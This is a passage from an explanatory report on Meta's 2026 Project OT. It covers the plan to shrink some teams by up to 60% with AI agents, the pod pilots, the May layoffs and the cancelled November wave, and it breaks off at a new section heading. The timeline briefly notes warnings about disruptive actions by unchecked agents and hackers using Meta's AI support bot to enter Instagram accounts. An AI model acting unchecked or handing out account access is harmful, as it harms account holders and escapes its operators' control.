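# Meta's Project OT: the 2026 plan to cut some teams by 60% and give the work to AI agents, and its reversal

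## Meta before the plan, and how the plan became known

Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, was a planning exercise at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In 2026 Meta's executives worked out how far they could shrink the company's teams if AI agents did much of the daily work. In the most drastic scenarios, some teams would have lost up to 60% of their people. Meta laid off about 10% of its staff on 20 May. A second round was due in November, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, called off the planning for it the night before the May layoffs. Most of this became public on 26 August, when Reuters published Katie Paul's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

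### Size, profit and spending

Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier, according to its *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (Meta, 2026). Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026.

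Meta was making a great deal of money while it drew up the plan. The second-quarter figures below come from its *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026), and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in that release minus the second quarter. The third-quarter figures come from Xinhua.

| 2026, in $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
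| Operating profit | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Net profit | 26.8 | 15.8 | 9.9 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

A tax benefit of about $5 billion raised first-quarter net profit. A $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health reduced third-quarter operating profit, which would otherwise have been about $22.9 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue falls within Meta's forecast of $73–76 billion, revenue for the whole year will be roughly $255–258 billion.

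The last two rows show the strain. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which for Meta are now mainly AI chips and data centres. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after that spending. Meta spent $72 billion on such assets in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported in May, and it raised the bottom of its 2026 forecast twice, from $125 billion in April to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October, while keeping the top at $145 billion. The "at least $130 billion" in most accounts of Project OT is the July figure. Meta's operations generated $115.8 billion in cash in 2025. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* reports that analysts expected the 2026 spending to use up that year's operating cash, based on estimates that the data company LSEG compiled and Reuters cited. Meta also borrowed, and its long-term debt rose from $58.7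 billion to $83.7 billion in the first six months of 2026.

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, argued that Meta was under no pressure to change so radically, given its record revenue and profits (Orosz, in *The Pulse*). He is right about the profits, but his argument is less convincing about cash. In March, when Reuters first reported that Meta was weighing large layoffs, the news digest Particle News wrote in its summary that managers had been asked for scenarios that would offset data-centre costs. Meta itself lists cost-cutting among the aims of Project OT. Orosz's hunch, as he calls it, is that Zuckerberg feared a faster start-up might do to Meta what Facebook once did to Myspace. Cost-cutting and fear of competition could both have been motives, and it is unclear from the public evidence how much each one counted.

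### The cuts of 2022–2023 and the rehiring

In 2022 and 2023, in what Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency", Meta eliminated about 21,000 jobs, around a quarter of its workforce, and removed layers of management. It then hired again, and Orosz notes that by 2025 headcount was back at its 2022 level, which led him to ask what the layoffs had been for. Within Project OT, a human-resources executive projected cuts at least as large as the earlier round. A quarter of the workforce at the end of 2025 would have been nearly 20,000 people.

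In October 2025, just before the plan, Meta moved to make a smaller cut of about 600 jobs in its AI unit. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2025), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would carry more of the load. This was the older argument that small teams need less coordination, and it didn't depend on AI doing anyone's work. Project OT added the argument that software could take over the tasks of the people who left.

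Estimates of Meta's headcount after May 2026 differ. Fortune estimated about 71,000, which is the December headcount minus the roughly 8,000 people who lost their jobs. Meta reported 75,472 employees on 30 June, but that figure still included those 8,000 people, most of whom were to drop out of the count by the end of September. Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees. This is lower than Fortune's estimate because headcount had also fallen by about 3,400 since December for other reasons.

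### AI agents and the "AI native" company

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction between steps. Given a fault in a program, an agent would find the relevant files, edit them, run the tests, correct its own mistakes and submit the finished code change (one edit to the company's software) for approval. A chatbot that explains the fault and then waits for the next question is not an agent in this sense. A person sets the agent's task and may check the result.

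A plan like Meta's depends on how much of the agents' work people still have to check. If a person must review everything an agent produces, the checking replaces the work saved. In a memo that Business Today (2026) quoted in May, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who ran its AI transformation, told employees that their role with agents was, for now, to "direct, review and help them improve". He added that people would soon not need to be involved in some tasks at all.

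"AI native" was Meta's internal phrase for a company that builds its workflows, teams and products around AI tools and agents from the start. In the planning for Project OT, according to The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026), this meant tools running whole workflows with minimal human oversight, managed by "talent-dense" teams, which are small teams of highly skilled people. The models for this were start-ups, some of them in Asia, that had organised themselves around AI while they were still small. Meta already had nearly 79,000 employees in existing teams, so it could not be AI native from the start. It would have to convert those teams and decide what would happen to the people in them.

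### How the plan came out

Reuters published the first report on Friday 13 March 2026. Citing three sources, it said senior executives had told leaders across Meta to prepare for layoffs that might reach 20% of the company or more. A Meta spokesperson dismissed the report as "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". Three days later, *Meta Doubles Down* (Jordamøn, 2026) calculated that a 20% cut would be roughly 16,000 jobs. In April Reuters reported that a first cut of 10% would come on 20 May and that more would follow later in the year, so a further round was public knowledge before the layoffs began. Paul's August investigation added the project's name, the November date, the scale of the scenarios and the last-minute cancellation.

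Paul worked from scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and from interviews with more than 20 people with knowledge of the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The evidence differs from claim to claim, and so does Meta's response.

| Claim | Paul's basis for it | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI would do much of the daily work, under smaller teams | One planning document and three people familiar with the project | Confirmed Project OT, as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority work |
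| Teams might shrink by up to 60% | Two of those three people | Confirmed, as scenarios for certain teams |
| Total cuts might match or exceed the earlier 25% | One document with a human-resources executive's projection | Said leaders cancelled the second wave before settling how many people would go |
| Two waves, in May and November | Internal planning documents | Confirmed |
| Agents raised the volume of code far more than the number of new features | Internal posts, one of them by Bosworth | Declined to comment |

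Meta objected mainly to the scope of the 60% figure. It said it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce, that several major units were excluded from the exercise, and that the scenarios always included moving people to other work instead of dismissing them. Paul had not claimed a company-wide cut of 60%, so the two accounts are compatible on that point. They differ on how many teams were involved. Paul's sources spoke of "many teams across Meta", while Meta speaks of certain teams. Because Meta declined to name the units, outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate. Meta also would not explain what it meant by the "AI systems" that were to help the heads of the new, larger units, though it insisted that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions.

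A scenario is also weaker evidence of Meta's intentions than a decision. Large companies draw up options they never expect to use, and Meta told Reuters that "it was never assumed" it would carry out every one. But Meta did carry out the first wave on the planned date, and it went ahead with some of the team redesign. The 60% scenarios were therefore part of a working plan with a timetable, even if no one had approved that number.

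Later accounts made some of the claims sound firmer than they were. Politis and The News International both attribute the 60% scenarios to internal documents, but Paul attributes them to two people. Orosz's written suspicion of a company-wide layoff of 30–40% was his own inference, and the only overall projection in Paul's account is the human-resources executive's. Most of the late-August coverage summarised the same Reuters text, so the number of articles adds little evidence.

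Other sources support parts of the story. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) drew on a memo by Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, that promised a "flatter" structure and "smaller teams". Michigan Public's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed to NPR on 20 May that the company had notified the employees it was laying off. Orosz spoke to engineers on the affected teams. None of these sources covers the decision of 19 May, and Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind or what Meta now plans. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (2026) suggested that the reasons were the agents' weak results and employees' anger. This is plausible because both existed at the time, but no document or named person has confirmed it.

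### Timeline

- 2025: Meta executives study AI start-ups, some on visits to Asia, and the company sets up its first small-team pilots.
- October 2025: Meta moves to cut about 600 jobs in its AI unit.
- January 2026: Zuckerberg and senior executives devise Project OT at a retreat in Hawaii.
- February 2026: Meta experiments with "AI-native pods", teams of about three to five people, by Orosz's dating.
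- About March 2026: A 1,000-person group in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality and hardware division, pilots pods, according to Particle News.
- 13 March 2026: Reuters reports that Meta may lay off 20% of its staff or more.
- April 2026: Meta tells employees that it will lay off about 10% of them in May.
- April 2026: An internal post warns of disruptive actions by unchecked AI agents.
- 18 May 2026: Gale's memo announces the transfer of 7,000 employees to AI work.
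- 19 May 2026: Zuckerberg calls off planning for the November wave.
- 20 May 2026: Meta lays off about 8,000 people.
- June 2026: Hackers use Meta's AI support bot to get into high-profile Instagram accounts.
- June 2026: Meta pauses the recording of employees' keystrokes and mouse movements.
- June 2026: At least 11 units have adopted pods.
- 16 June 2026: Orosz publishes *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (2026).
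- Mid-June 2026: Emily Dalton Smith, head of product for the "AI for work" programme, is leaving, according to Dunya News' *Meta head of product for 'AI for work' transformation is leaving company* (2026).
- July 2026: Zuckerberg tells a company town hall that agents have not advanced as fast as he expected.
- July 2026: Meta promotes an optimistic view of AI in a video advertisement, which Fortune (2026) links to a public backlash.
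- Mid-2026: Twenty-six employees sue Meta over how it chose people for the May layoffs.
- 26 August 2026: Reuters publishes Paul's investigation, and Meta confirms Project OT.
- September 2026: Managers return to parts of Meta.
- 21 October 2026: Meta reports its third-quarter results and raises the lower end of its spending forecast to $135 billion.
- November 2026: The month originally set for the second wave.

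## The small-team pilots that came first

Meta was trying out very small teams before Project OT existed. When Zuckerberg and his executives met in Hawaii in January 2026, the company had already started at least one pilot, and employees had an internal guide to copying it. TechSpot traces Project OT to an effort to speed up product development, which was also the aim of that first pilot. The guide contained the more drastic idea that three to five people with AI tools could replace 10 to 20.

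### From Asia to five pods

Alex Schultz, Meta's chief data officer, and Naomi Gleit, its head of product, visited Asia in 2025. Reuters, as quoted by Orosz, cites three people familiar with the trips who said the two executives admired how start-ups there had built their organisation charts around AI. Meta's executives also commissioned research into how AI start-ups organised themselves, and set up pilots to work out what "AI native" would mean at Meta. Paul bases this on one source familiar with the research and on internal documents describing the pilots.

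Gleit's account is a little different. According to The Next Web, she told Reuters in June 2026 that she had often worked from Meta's Singapore office, and that some teams in California and New York had drawn inspiration from how people worked there. She also said that many of the ideas came from the teams themselves. Both accounts could be true, but Singapore's example supports the model more than the start-ups' does, because people there had at least made it work with Meta's own software and rules. Neither Orosz nor The Next Web names the start-ups, so readers cannot check how large those companies were or how well they did.

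Ime Archibong, a vice-president of product management, led the best-documented pilot. In 2025 he started five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer, according to Arise TV's *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave*. Together they had 15 to 20 people, in a company of nearly 79,000. Traditional product teams planned six months at a time, but the pods had to produce prototypes in four-week sprints. If each pod produced one prototype per sprint, the five could have tried about 30 ideas in six months.

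Archibong compared this to a fast break in basketball, an attack launched before the defence is in position. It "lets you take more shots – and better ones", he wrote in an internal post, and he expected AI tools to let teams explore more ideas at lower cost. This argument is about choosing what to build: if prototypes are cheap, a team can make several and drop the bad ones, and the company can benefit without employing fewer people. Prototyping is also the part of product work best suited to a tiny team, because nobody has to keep prototypes running for millions of users.

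### The AI-Native Playbook

By October 2025, Meta had described the model for other teams in an internal post titled "AI-Native Playbook". An imaginary unit of 40 people helps illustrate the changes.

In the traditional structure, those 40 people work in two to four teams of 10 to 20 specialists. The playbook replaces such teams with pods of three to five. If everyone stays, the unit has ten pods of four.

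Inside a pod, engineers, designers and product managers (who decide what a product should do) all have the title "builder". The reasoning seems to be that AI tools let an engineer produce a usable design, or a designer produce working code, so the pod rarely has to wait for a specialist. A pod of four is also too small to include a full set of specialists.

This structure removes layers of middle management. Politis describes ten pods of three to five people each, all reporting directly to one unit head, who oversees 30 to 50 people.

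In a related announcement, Meta described a "village approach" that split the ordinary manager's job in two. Pod leads manage each pod's daily work but have no formal authority over their colleagues. That authority belongs to the unit head, who sees much less of the work. Weekly half-hour conversations with each employee in a 40-person unit would take the unit head 20 hours a week. Meta planned to support unit heads with human-resources staff and the AI systems that it later declined to describe.

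The last change in the playbook was that "agent-assisted analysis" would set each day's priorities, a job that product managers and team managers would otherwise share. The published accounts don't explain how this would work. The phrase could mean that agents would sort through bug reports and usage data and propose what to fix first, with a person making the choice, or that builders would take their tasks directly from the software, which would be a much larger change. A Project OT document that Arise TV quotes is no more specific: "AI-ready tools and agents interact, workflows are automated, new builds are AI-first."

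### Reality Labs and the spread to 11 units

Around March 2026 Meta tried the structure on a much larger group, the roughly 1,000 people in Reality Labs who build tools for software developers. Business Insider obtained the internal memo, and the three reports cited here all rely on it. The Decoder's *Meta tests new way of working with "AI-native pods" to boost productivity* lists the three new titles, "AI Builder", "AI Pod Lead" and "AI Org Lead", and gives the goal as a major jump in productivity and product quality. According to daily.dev, org leads supervise the pod leads and handle performance reviews and promotions. Heise's *Meta cuts jobs and advances AI restructuring* adds that unspecified AI systems were to support those reviews.

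Meta was laying off several hundred people in Reality Labs at the time, but it said the layoffs were unrelated to the pods and that team size would stay the same. If so, Meta was regrouping these employees without reducing their number. A thousand people would form between 200 and 333 pods of three to five.

A company can therefore use the playbook's model to reorganize 12 people into three pods of four, or to cut them to a single pod of four. By Meta's description, Reality Labs was a trial of the first approach. The Project OT scenarios that shrank some teams by up to 60% were much closer to the second. Even a very successful trial at Reality Labs would have shown little about whether a third of the people could do all the work.

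By June 2026, at least 11 units, including engineering and research teams, had adopted some version of pods. The count doesn't show how many people were involved or how closely each unit followed the playbook. Meta described the changes as teams testing different ways of becoming more agile.

The pod lead was the weak point. One employee told to manage a pod complained in an internal post, quoted by TechSpot, of getting no manager training and "not getting access to ratings & manager tools". A lead in that position can assign tasks but has little ability to reward good work and no formal means of dealing with poor work. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but the problem follows directly from the design, since the village approach gave no pod lead formal authority. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reported that in September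 Meta began asking some engineers in a key AI division whether they would like to lead teams again.

### No published results

No measured results from the pods seem to be public. Accounts of Archibong's pilot describe how he set it up and what he hoped for, but not how many prototypes the pods finished, how many of those became products, or how the pods compared with ordinary teams. Meta may have such figures, but they would cover only a short period, because the pilot began in 2025 and the playbook was out by October. Each pod had time for at most nine or ten sprints before Meta recommended the model to others. That is long enough to see whether a small team can build quickly, but too short to see how it copes with losing two members.

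Zuckerberg came closest to a verdict at the July town hall, where he said that the company's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", according to a Reuters report quoted in *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026). He also recalled that in January and February his top people had worried about adapting too slowly, and that executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By his account, then, worry about speed and faith in the tools drove the decision to go further. In the remarks that Marneedi quotes, he did not mention any results from the pilots.

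Some Meta engineers have published successes with AI tools, but these are weak evidence about how large a team should be. Ian Thomas, who leads teams in the part of Reality Labs that builds the virtual world Horizon Worlds, told a conference that his group had reached 90% code coverage (the share of a program that automated tests exercise) in record time. An agent that writes tests quickly is useful to a team of 15 as well as to a team of four. The internal figures on code and features that Paul obtained cover the whole company, and nobody can separate the pods' results from those of other teams.

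### The arithmetic of a smaller team

The size of the cut depends on where in the playbook's ranges a team starts and ends. The last column below shows how much work each remaining person must do, with help from agents, to keep the team's output the same.

| Team before | Team after | Cut | Work per remaining person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 2 times as much |
| 10 | 4 | 60% | 2.5 times |
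| 10 | 3 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 20 | 8 (two pods of four) | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 5 | 75% | 4 times |
| 20 | 3 | 85% | 6.7 times |

Orosz connects the 60% figure to an internal slide that compared a "traditional" team with an "AI-native" one. The figure matches, since going from ten people to four is a 60% cut. But 60% is near the low end of the cuts the playbook implies when one pod replaces one team. Meta's most drastic scenarios for real teams cut less than a literal reading of the playbook would, perhaps because the planners started from teams of about ten or gave larger teams two pods. No public document shows how they reached the number.

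The last column also shows how much work the agents would have to do. Suppose checking an agent's work takes a quarter of the time the task used to take a person. Each hour of work the team hands over then saves 45 minutes, so the team must hand over 80% of its work to save 60% of its hours. If checking takes 40% of the original time, the team must hand over everything. If checking takes longer than that, the team cannot shrink by 60% and maintain its output unless the smaller team saves enough time in other ways, such as having fewer meetings.

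Meta's own engineers have since described checking agents' work as the limit. *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) explains how a small team built Forum, a new app for Facebook groups, with an agent that plans, writes, tests and corrects code in a loop while an engineer supervises. It reports that without reliable automatic tests, the bottleneck only moves from writing code to reviewing code that looks finished but isn't. The team therefore required the agent's work to pass tests and visual checks before an engineer saw it. Engineers still signed off every change that shipped, and some stages needed an engineer in every round.

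### Whether very small teams work

One argument for small teams is that they need less coordination. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to keep each other informed. That is 190 pairs for a team of 20, 45 for a team of ten and six for a team of four. Small teams also make decisions faster, as Wang argued when Meta cut its AI unit. Orosz, who is otherwise hostile to the plan, accepts both points.

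Part of this saving disappears in a large company. A start-up with four employees has six pairs of people and nobody else to consult. The imaginary unit of 40 has ten pods, which form 45 pairs that may depend on each other's work, and one unit head settles disputes between them. Pods save the most time when each one owns something separate, and may save very little in an old product where every part is connected to every other part.

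Orosz lists several drawbacks alongside the savings. One is that small teams have less cover for absences. If one person is on holiday, another is ill and a third is at an appointment, a pod of five has two people left, while a team of 15 is hardly affected. Roughly, if each person is away one working day in ten, independently of the others, a pod of four would be missing at least half its people about once a month, and a team of 12 about once in seven years.

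On-call duty is a harder constraint. Engineers who run a live service take turns responding when something breaks, day and night. Orosz's rule of thumb is that a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. With weekly turns, each of the six is on duty every sixth week, while the three engineers in one of Archibong's pods would be on duty every third. A pod of three to five people falls short of six even if every builder, including designers, can take a turn. In *The Reinvention of the Dev Team*, Hannah Foxwell (2026) says engineering leaders must protect sustainable on-call work, along with broader, more generalist skills, as agents speed up coding.

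Meta could solve both problems by sharing people across a unit, since 30 to 50 employees are plenty for an on-call rota. But the engineer on call would then often have to respond to alerts from another pod's software, much of it written by agents. To prepare for this, the pods would have to spend time explaining their systems to each other, which is the coordination they were meant to avoid.

Loss of knowledge is Orosz's most serious objection, because a rota can't fix it. People who have worked on a system for years know why it has its odd features and what tends to break. He spoke to teams at Meta whose key engineers had moved to other work in the spring, taking that knowledge with them. He also reports that some teams that lost 30–40% of their people struggled with their workload. Those losses were well short of 60%, but they were also sudden, so they don't show how a team would cope with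 shrinking by the same amount over several years.

Graham Lee, a software engineer who favors small teams, makes a similar point about knowledge. He describes the ideal small team as expert peers who know the problem and the product thoroughly (Lee (2026), in *A handful of trusted peers over a thousand closely managed contributors*). Orosz's own example of a small team that works is almost the same. Its members are very senior, have good judgment and outstanding knowledge of their field, and no longer care much about professional growth. A company that makes pods by moving people out of larger teams can easily lose the experts those pods need.

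Orosz's remaining objections are about the longer term. Large teams have slack, or time not taken up by urgent work, and he argues that new ideas often come from it. Engineers in large teams also learn from each other. Someone who works with three colleagues and a set of agents gets less feedback and mentoring than someone in a team of 15, and may be slower to learn to notice when an agent is wrong. A "talent-dense" pod needs people who can do this. If Meta stopped training them in larger teams, it would have to hire them from companies that still did, or find a way to train builders inside a pod.

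The main evidence for the model is that some AI start-ups do well with very few people. Meyer (2026), in *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function*, names Lovable and Every, along with Block and Cognizant, among the companies now getting results from redesigned management. Orosz agrees that engineering teams at start-ups are getting much smaller. He mentions a human-resources software company with 70 engineers where a single engineer runs each project, and the company says this works well. These are mostly the companies' own reports, and start-ups that tried the same thing and failed are less likely to be reported.

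The successful start-ups also grew slowly and never went through mass layoffs, as Orosz points out. The people who built the product are still there, and the product has never needed more people than the company has. Meta would have reached the same team size with systems that larger teams had built, and with most of the builders gone. Of Meyer's four companies, Block is closest to Meta's case, since it laid off about 4,000 people in February, or about 40% of its workforce. That makes it a better test of the plan than any start-up, but the layoffs are too recent to support firm conclusions.

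Meyer argues that companies cannot become AI native by retrofitting. She compares them to early factory owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor, left the rest of the floor alone and saw no gain for decades, while the winners rebuilt the floor around small motors in every machine. Her argument supports the playbook's approach of redesigning teams rather than just handing out tools. But redesign was harder for Meta because billions of people were already using its products. Forum avoided that difficulty because its engineers built a new app from scratch and had no old team to shrink. Meta comes closest to a start-up's conditions when it builds new products, and Archibong's five pods, with their four-week prototypes, were doing similar work.

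## The plan for two waves of cuts

Project OT applied the small-team model from the pilots to existing teams and set a timetable for shrinking them. Zuckerberg and his closest executives devised it in January 2026 at his compound in Hawaii, where they hold an annual leadership retreat. In *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, a Chinese account of the Reuters findings, Tina (2026) writes that the executives imagined one very capable person with AI tools doing work that once needed a larger team.

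According to Tina, the planning document's definition of "AI native" included selling AI agents to other companies, a business Meta began to pursue in June. If Meta could run its own teams on agents, that would have helped it sell them.

The first wave was due in May and the second in November, ten months after the retreat. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that Meta treated a forecast of what agents would be able to do as capacity it already had. In his view, a company should first check that agents work reliably, then give them more authority, then remove human controls, and only then cut staff. His criticism fits the May wave best, because the six months between the waves gave Meta time to see how its smaller teams coped. However, the published accounts don't show that the second wave depended on the results.

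### What the teams had to work out

Meta told Reuters that it had asked some teams to plan for "the potential impact of redeployments, open role closures and cuts", in a statement that Arise TV reproduces. Such planning means assuming a smaller team and working out which roles would go, where people might move and what work the remaining staff could still do. It is unclear whether Meta's executives set the target sizes or let each team propose its own.

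Meta closed 6,000 unfilled roles as part of the restructuring, according to a message from Gale, its chief people officer, cited by the Israeli technology news site CTech. Together with the roughly 8,000 layoffs in May, this removed about 14,000 of some 84,000 posts, or one in six.

Meta also planned to push out people it considered poor performers. It had done this before. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told managers that cutting low performers would make room to "bring new people in", according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg warns Meta staff of intense year ahead* (2025). Under Project OT, these departures would add to the layoffs, so Meta probably didn't intend to replace everyone who left.

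Redeploying employees makes their old teams smaller without reducing the company's total headcount. Some of the 7,000 people Meta moved in May went to Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator. CTech describes both as part of an effort to develop agents that can do workplace tasks on their own. For these employees, redeployment was an alternative to losing their jobs, but it was also part of the automation plan, because they would help build the technology that was supposed to make smaller teams possible.

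The number of people who would lose their jobs in a 60% cut depends on this mix. Suppose a team has 100 posts, 90 of them filled, and Meta reduces it to 40. It closes the ten vacancies, pushes out five poor performers, moves 25 people to other units and lays off 20. The team has 60% fewer posts, but Meta has laid off 22% of its 90 members. Without the transfers, Meta would have laid off 45 people, or half the original members.

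Accounts differ on what the 60% included. TechSpot lists layoffs, hiring freezes and performance-related exits, while Orosz describes layoffs and moves to other parts of the business. Meta's statement lists redeployments first, so the figure probably included people who would have stayed at the company.

Outlook Business' *Meta wanted AI to replace humans* describes the 60% as spread across the two waves. If that is right, cutting about 37% of a team's current members in each wave would have been enough. TechSpot reports that transfers and layoffs had reduced some engineering units by as much as 30% by the end of May. To reach 60%, a unit that had lost 30% would have had to lose another 43% of its remaining members in November. Nobody has reported whether these units were among the teams with a 60% scenario.

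### Paying the people who stayed

According to Tina, two people told Reuters that Meta planned to give part of the savings to high performers, especially those with AI engineering skills. TechSpot describes the planned rewards as large pay packages for top AI engineers. Meta's human-resources department also created a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent".

Each remaining employee could earn much more. For example, if Meta cut a team of ten equally paid people to four and gave those four half of the saved salaries, each would earn 75% more, and the team's total pay would still fall by 30%. This could make sense for a company that wanted "talent-dense" teams, because a team of four depends heavily on each member and AI companies compete hard for the same engineers.

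It also makes the layoffs a weaker way to pay for data centres. Even if Meta had kept all the savings, they would have been small next to its AI spending. If 20,000 departing employees had each cost an assumed $500,000 a year, Meta would have saved $10 billion a year, less than 8% of the $130 billion it planned to spend on AI infrastructure and other long-lived assets in 2026.

Meta was already changing how it rewarded employees in the month it retreated from the plan. Its new performance review system, Checkpoint, sorts employees into four categories and pays top performers extra, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). Checkpoint is consistent with the plan's approach to pay, but no published account connects it to Project OT.

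### 60%, 25% and 10%

Headlines about Project OT tend to conflate three percentages that measure different things. The table converts them, along with two other circulating figures, into headcounts, based on a workforce of around 78,000 before the May layoffs, the number in Futurism's *Grim Zucker*.

| Share | Share of what | People | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | Certain teams | Up to six in every ten members of those teams; total unknown | Scenarios, confirmed by Meta |
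| About 25% or more | The company | 19,500 or more | One human-resources executive's projection |
| 10% | The company | About 7,800 (usually given as 8,000) | Carried out on 20 May |
| 20% or more | The company | 15,600 or more | Reuters report in March, which Meta called speculative |
| 30–40% | The company | 23,400–31,200 | A guess by Orosz |

Sixty per cent of the whole company would have been 46,800 people, a cut that no source has reported.

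The 25% figure comes from a comparison with the 21,000 job cuts of 2022 and 2023. The executive projected cuts "as big as or bigger than" those, in Paul's words. This could mean the same share of a smaller company, which would be 19,500 people, or the same number of people, 21,000, which would be 27% of the 2026 workforce.

On either reading, the projection was about two and a half times the size of the cuts Meta made in May. If it covered both waves, November's would have been the larger one, with at least 11,500 to 13,000 layoffs. The number would be somewhat lower if the executive also counted other departures, such as the roughly 1,500 people who, according to Futurism, Meta dismissed from Reality Labs in January. Tina describes the projection as the result if Meta carried out every scenario, which would make it closer to a worst case than a forecast. Paul doesn't include that condition.

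Cutting a quarter of the company would also have gone further than the cut Reuters first reported in March. Particle.news' *Reports Say Meta Weighs Cuts of Up to 20%* cites an outside analysis that a 20% cut could leave Meta with about 63,000 employees, its lowest since 2021. Under the executive's projection, it would have had 58,500 or fewer.

It is unclear how the 60% scenarios fit with the 25% projection. If Meta moved nobody to other units, it could reach 19,500 layoffs by cutting 60% only from teams with a total of 32,500 members (42% of the company). But in May it moved almost as many people as it laid off. At that ratio, reaching 19,500 layoffs would require 60% cuts to teams with a total of about 61,000 members (78% of the company). That is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that it excluded several major units.

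The figures may differ because many other teams faced smaller cuts, or because Meta expected to lay off a larger share of people in November and move fewer. The executive may also have been working from a different set of scenarios. No source supports multiplying 60% by Meta's headcount or treating 25% as the average of the team scenarios.

Orosz seems to have based his guess of 30–40% partly on the executive's projection, which he summarises as a bigger layoff than the one in 2022–2023. But Paul's wording also allows for a layoff of the same size, so the evidence supports 25% at least as well as 30%.

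### Meta's position and the documents

Meta's main defence is that the scenarios were planning exercises, not predetermined decisions, according to People Matters' *Meta considered cutting teams by 60%, employee backlash helped slow restructuring*. Meta also says that moving people to other work was always an option, and that leaders dropped the second wave before deciding its size.

The main defence is fairly convincing for the 60% figure but weaker for the two waves, because Meta had planned to restructure twice, even if it hadn't decided how much to cut. Less than ten weeks after its spokesperson dismissed the first Reuters report as speculative, Meta laid off half as large a share of its staff as the report had mentioned.

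The evidence also partly supports Meta on redeployment. Paul writes that some employees would have been offered roles in new units, and Meta did move 7,000 people in May. But the possibility of redeployment didn't guarantee every employee a new role. About 8,000 people lost their jobs the same week, and nobody outside Meta knows what balance of layoffs and transfers it intended for November.

The human-resources executive's projection was an estimate, so it doesn't contradict Meta's claim that it never settled the size of the second wave. But the executive, whose department handles layoffs, expected far more of them than Meta carried out in May. Paul's published findings don't show whether Zuckerberg had accepted the estimate or whether it was still current by 19 May.

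Some accounts misstate what he cancelled. People Matters writes that Meta abandoned the second wave shortly before implementing it, but that wave was planned for November, more than five months away, while the first was hours away. Tina reports that Meta said it had cancelled all of Project OT, while The Next Web and Politis report only that Meta dropped the second wave. Their version fits what happened next, since Meta went ahead with the May layoffs and transfers and kept introducing pods.

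Meta won't name the excluded units, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Michigan Public reports that on the day of the layoffs, Meta spokesperson Erica Sackin also declined to tell NPR which teams were growing or shrinking. A 60% cut to every other team would have removed 23,400 people from their teams if the excluded units employed half of Meta's staff, or about 9,400 if they employed four-fifths. Both figures include people who would have moved elsewhere in the company. The lower figure is less than the 15,000 people Meta laid off or moved in May.

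## The May layoffs and the cancelled second wave

Meta's employees learned about the layoffs piece by piece, usually from Reuters before they heard from their own executives. When the first report appeared on 13 March, Meta had not set a date or a final number. Paul, Horwitz and Seetharaman wrote in that report that executives wanted to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare for the efficiency they expected from AI-assisted workers. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the report "speculative" but did not deny that planning was under way. According to Politis, executives told senior managers to prepare their staff for roles that would "evolve" because of AI.

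### From the leaks to the April memo

On 17 April, Reuters' *Meta targets May 20 for first wave of layoffs* (2026) reported that the first round would cut about 10% of the workforce on 20 May. Three sources said that more cuts would follow in the second half of the year, though Meta had not decided when or how many. They added, a month before Zuckerberg's reversal, that executives might change their plans as they watched AI's capabilities develop.

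Meta confirmed the first round of layoffs on 23 April. Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) prints the memo in which Gale announced the layoffs and the closing of about 6,000 open roles. She wrote that Meta would normally have worked out more details before the announcement, but the news had leaked. NPR's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo was genuine. Laid-off employees in the United States would get 16 weeks' base pay, two more weeks for each year of service, and 18 months of health cover.

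By then employees had waited 41 days for their leaders to address the March report. Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) reports that many had been replying to executives' posts on Workplace, Meta's internal network, with pictures of elephants, meaning the elephant in the room. They then had to wait another 27 days to find out who would be laid off, because Meta planned to email people on the day of the layoffs. Gale called this "nearly a month of ambiguity".

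Her memo also left open whether there would be a second round of layoffs. Business Today wrote that Meta might cut another 10%, which would have brought the year's total to roughly the 20% in the March report.

### How Meta justified the cut

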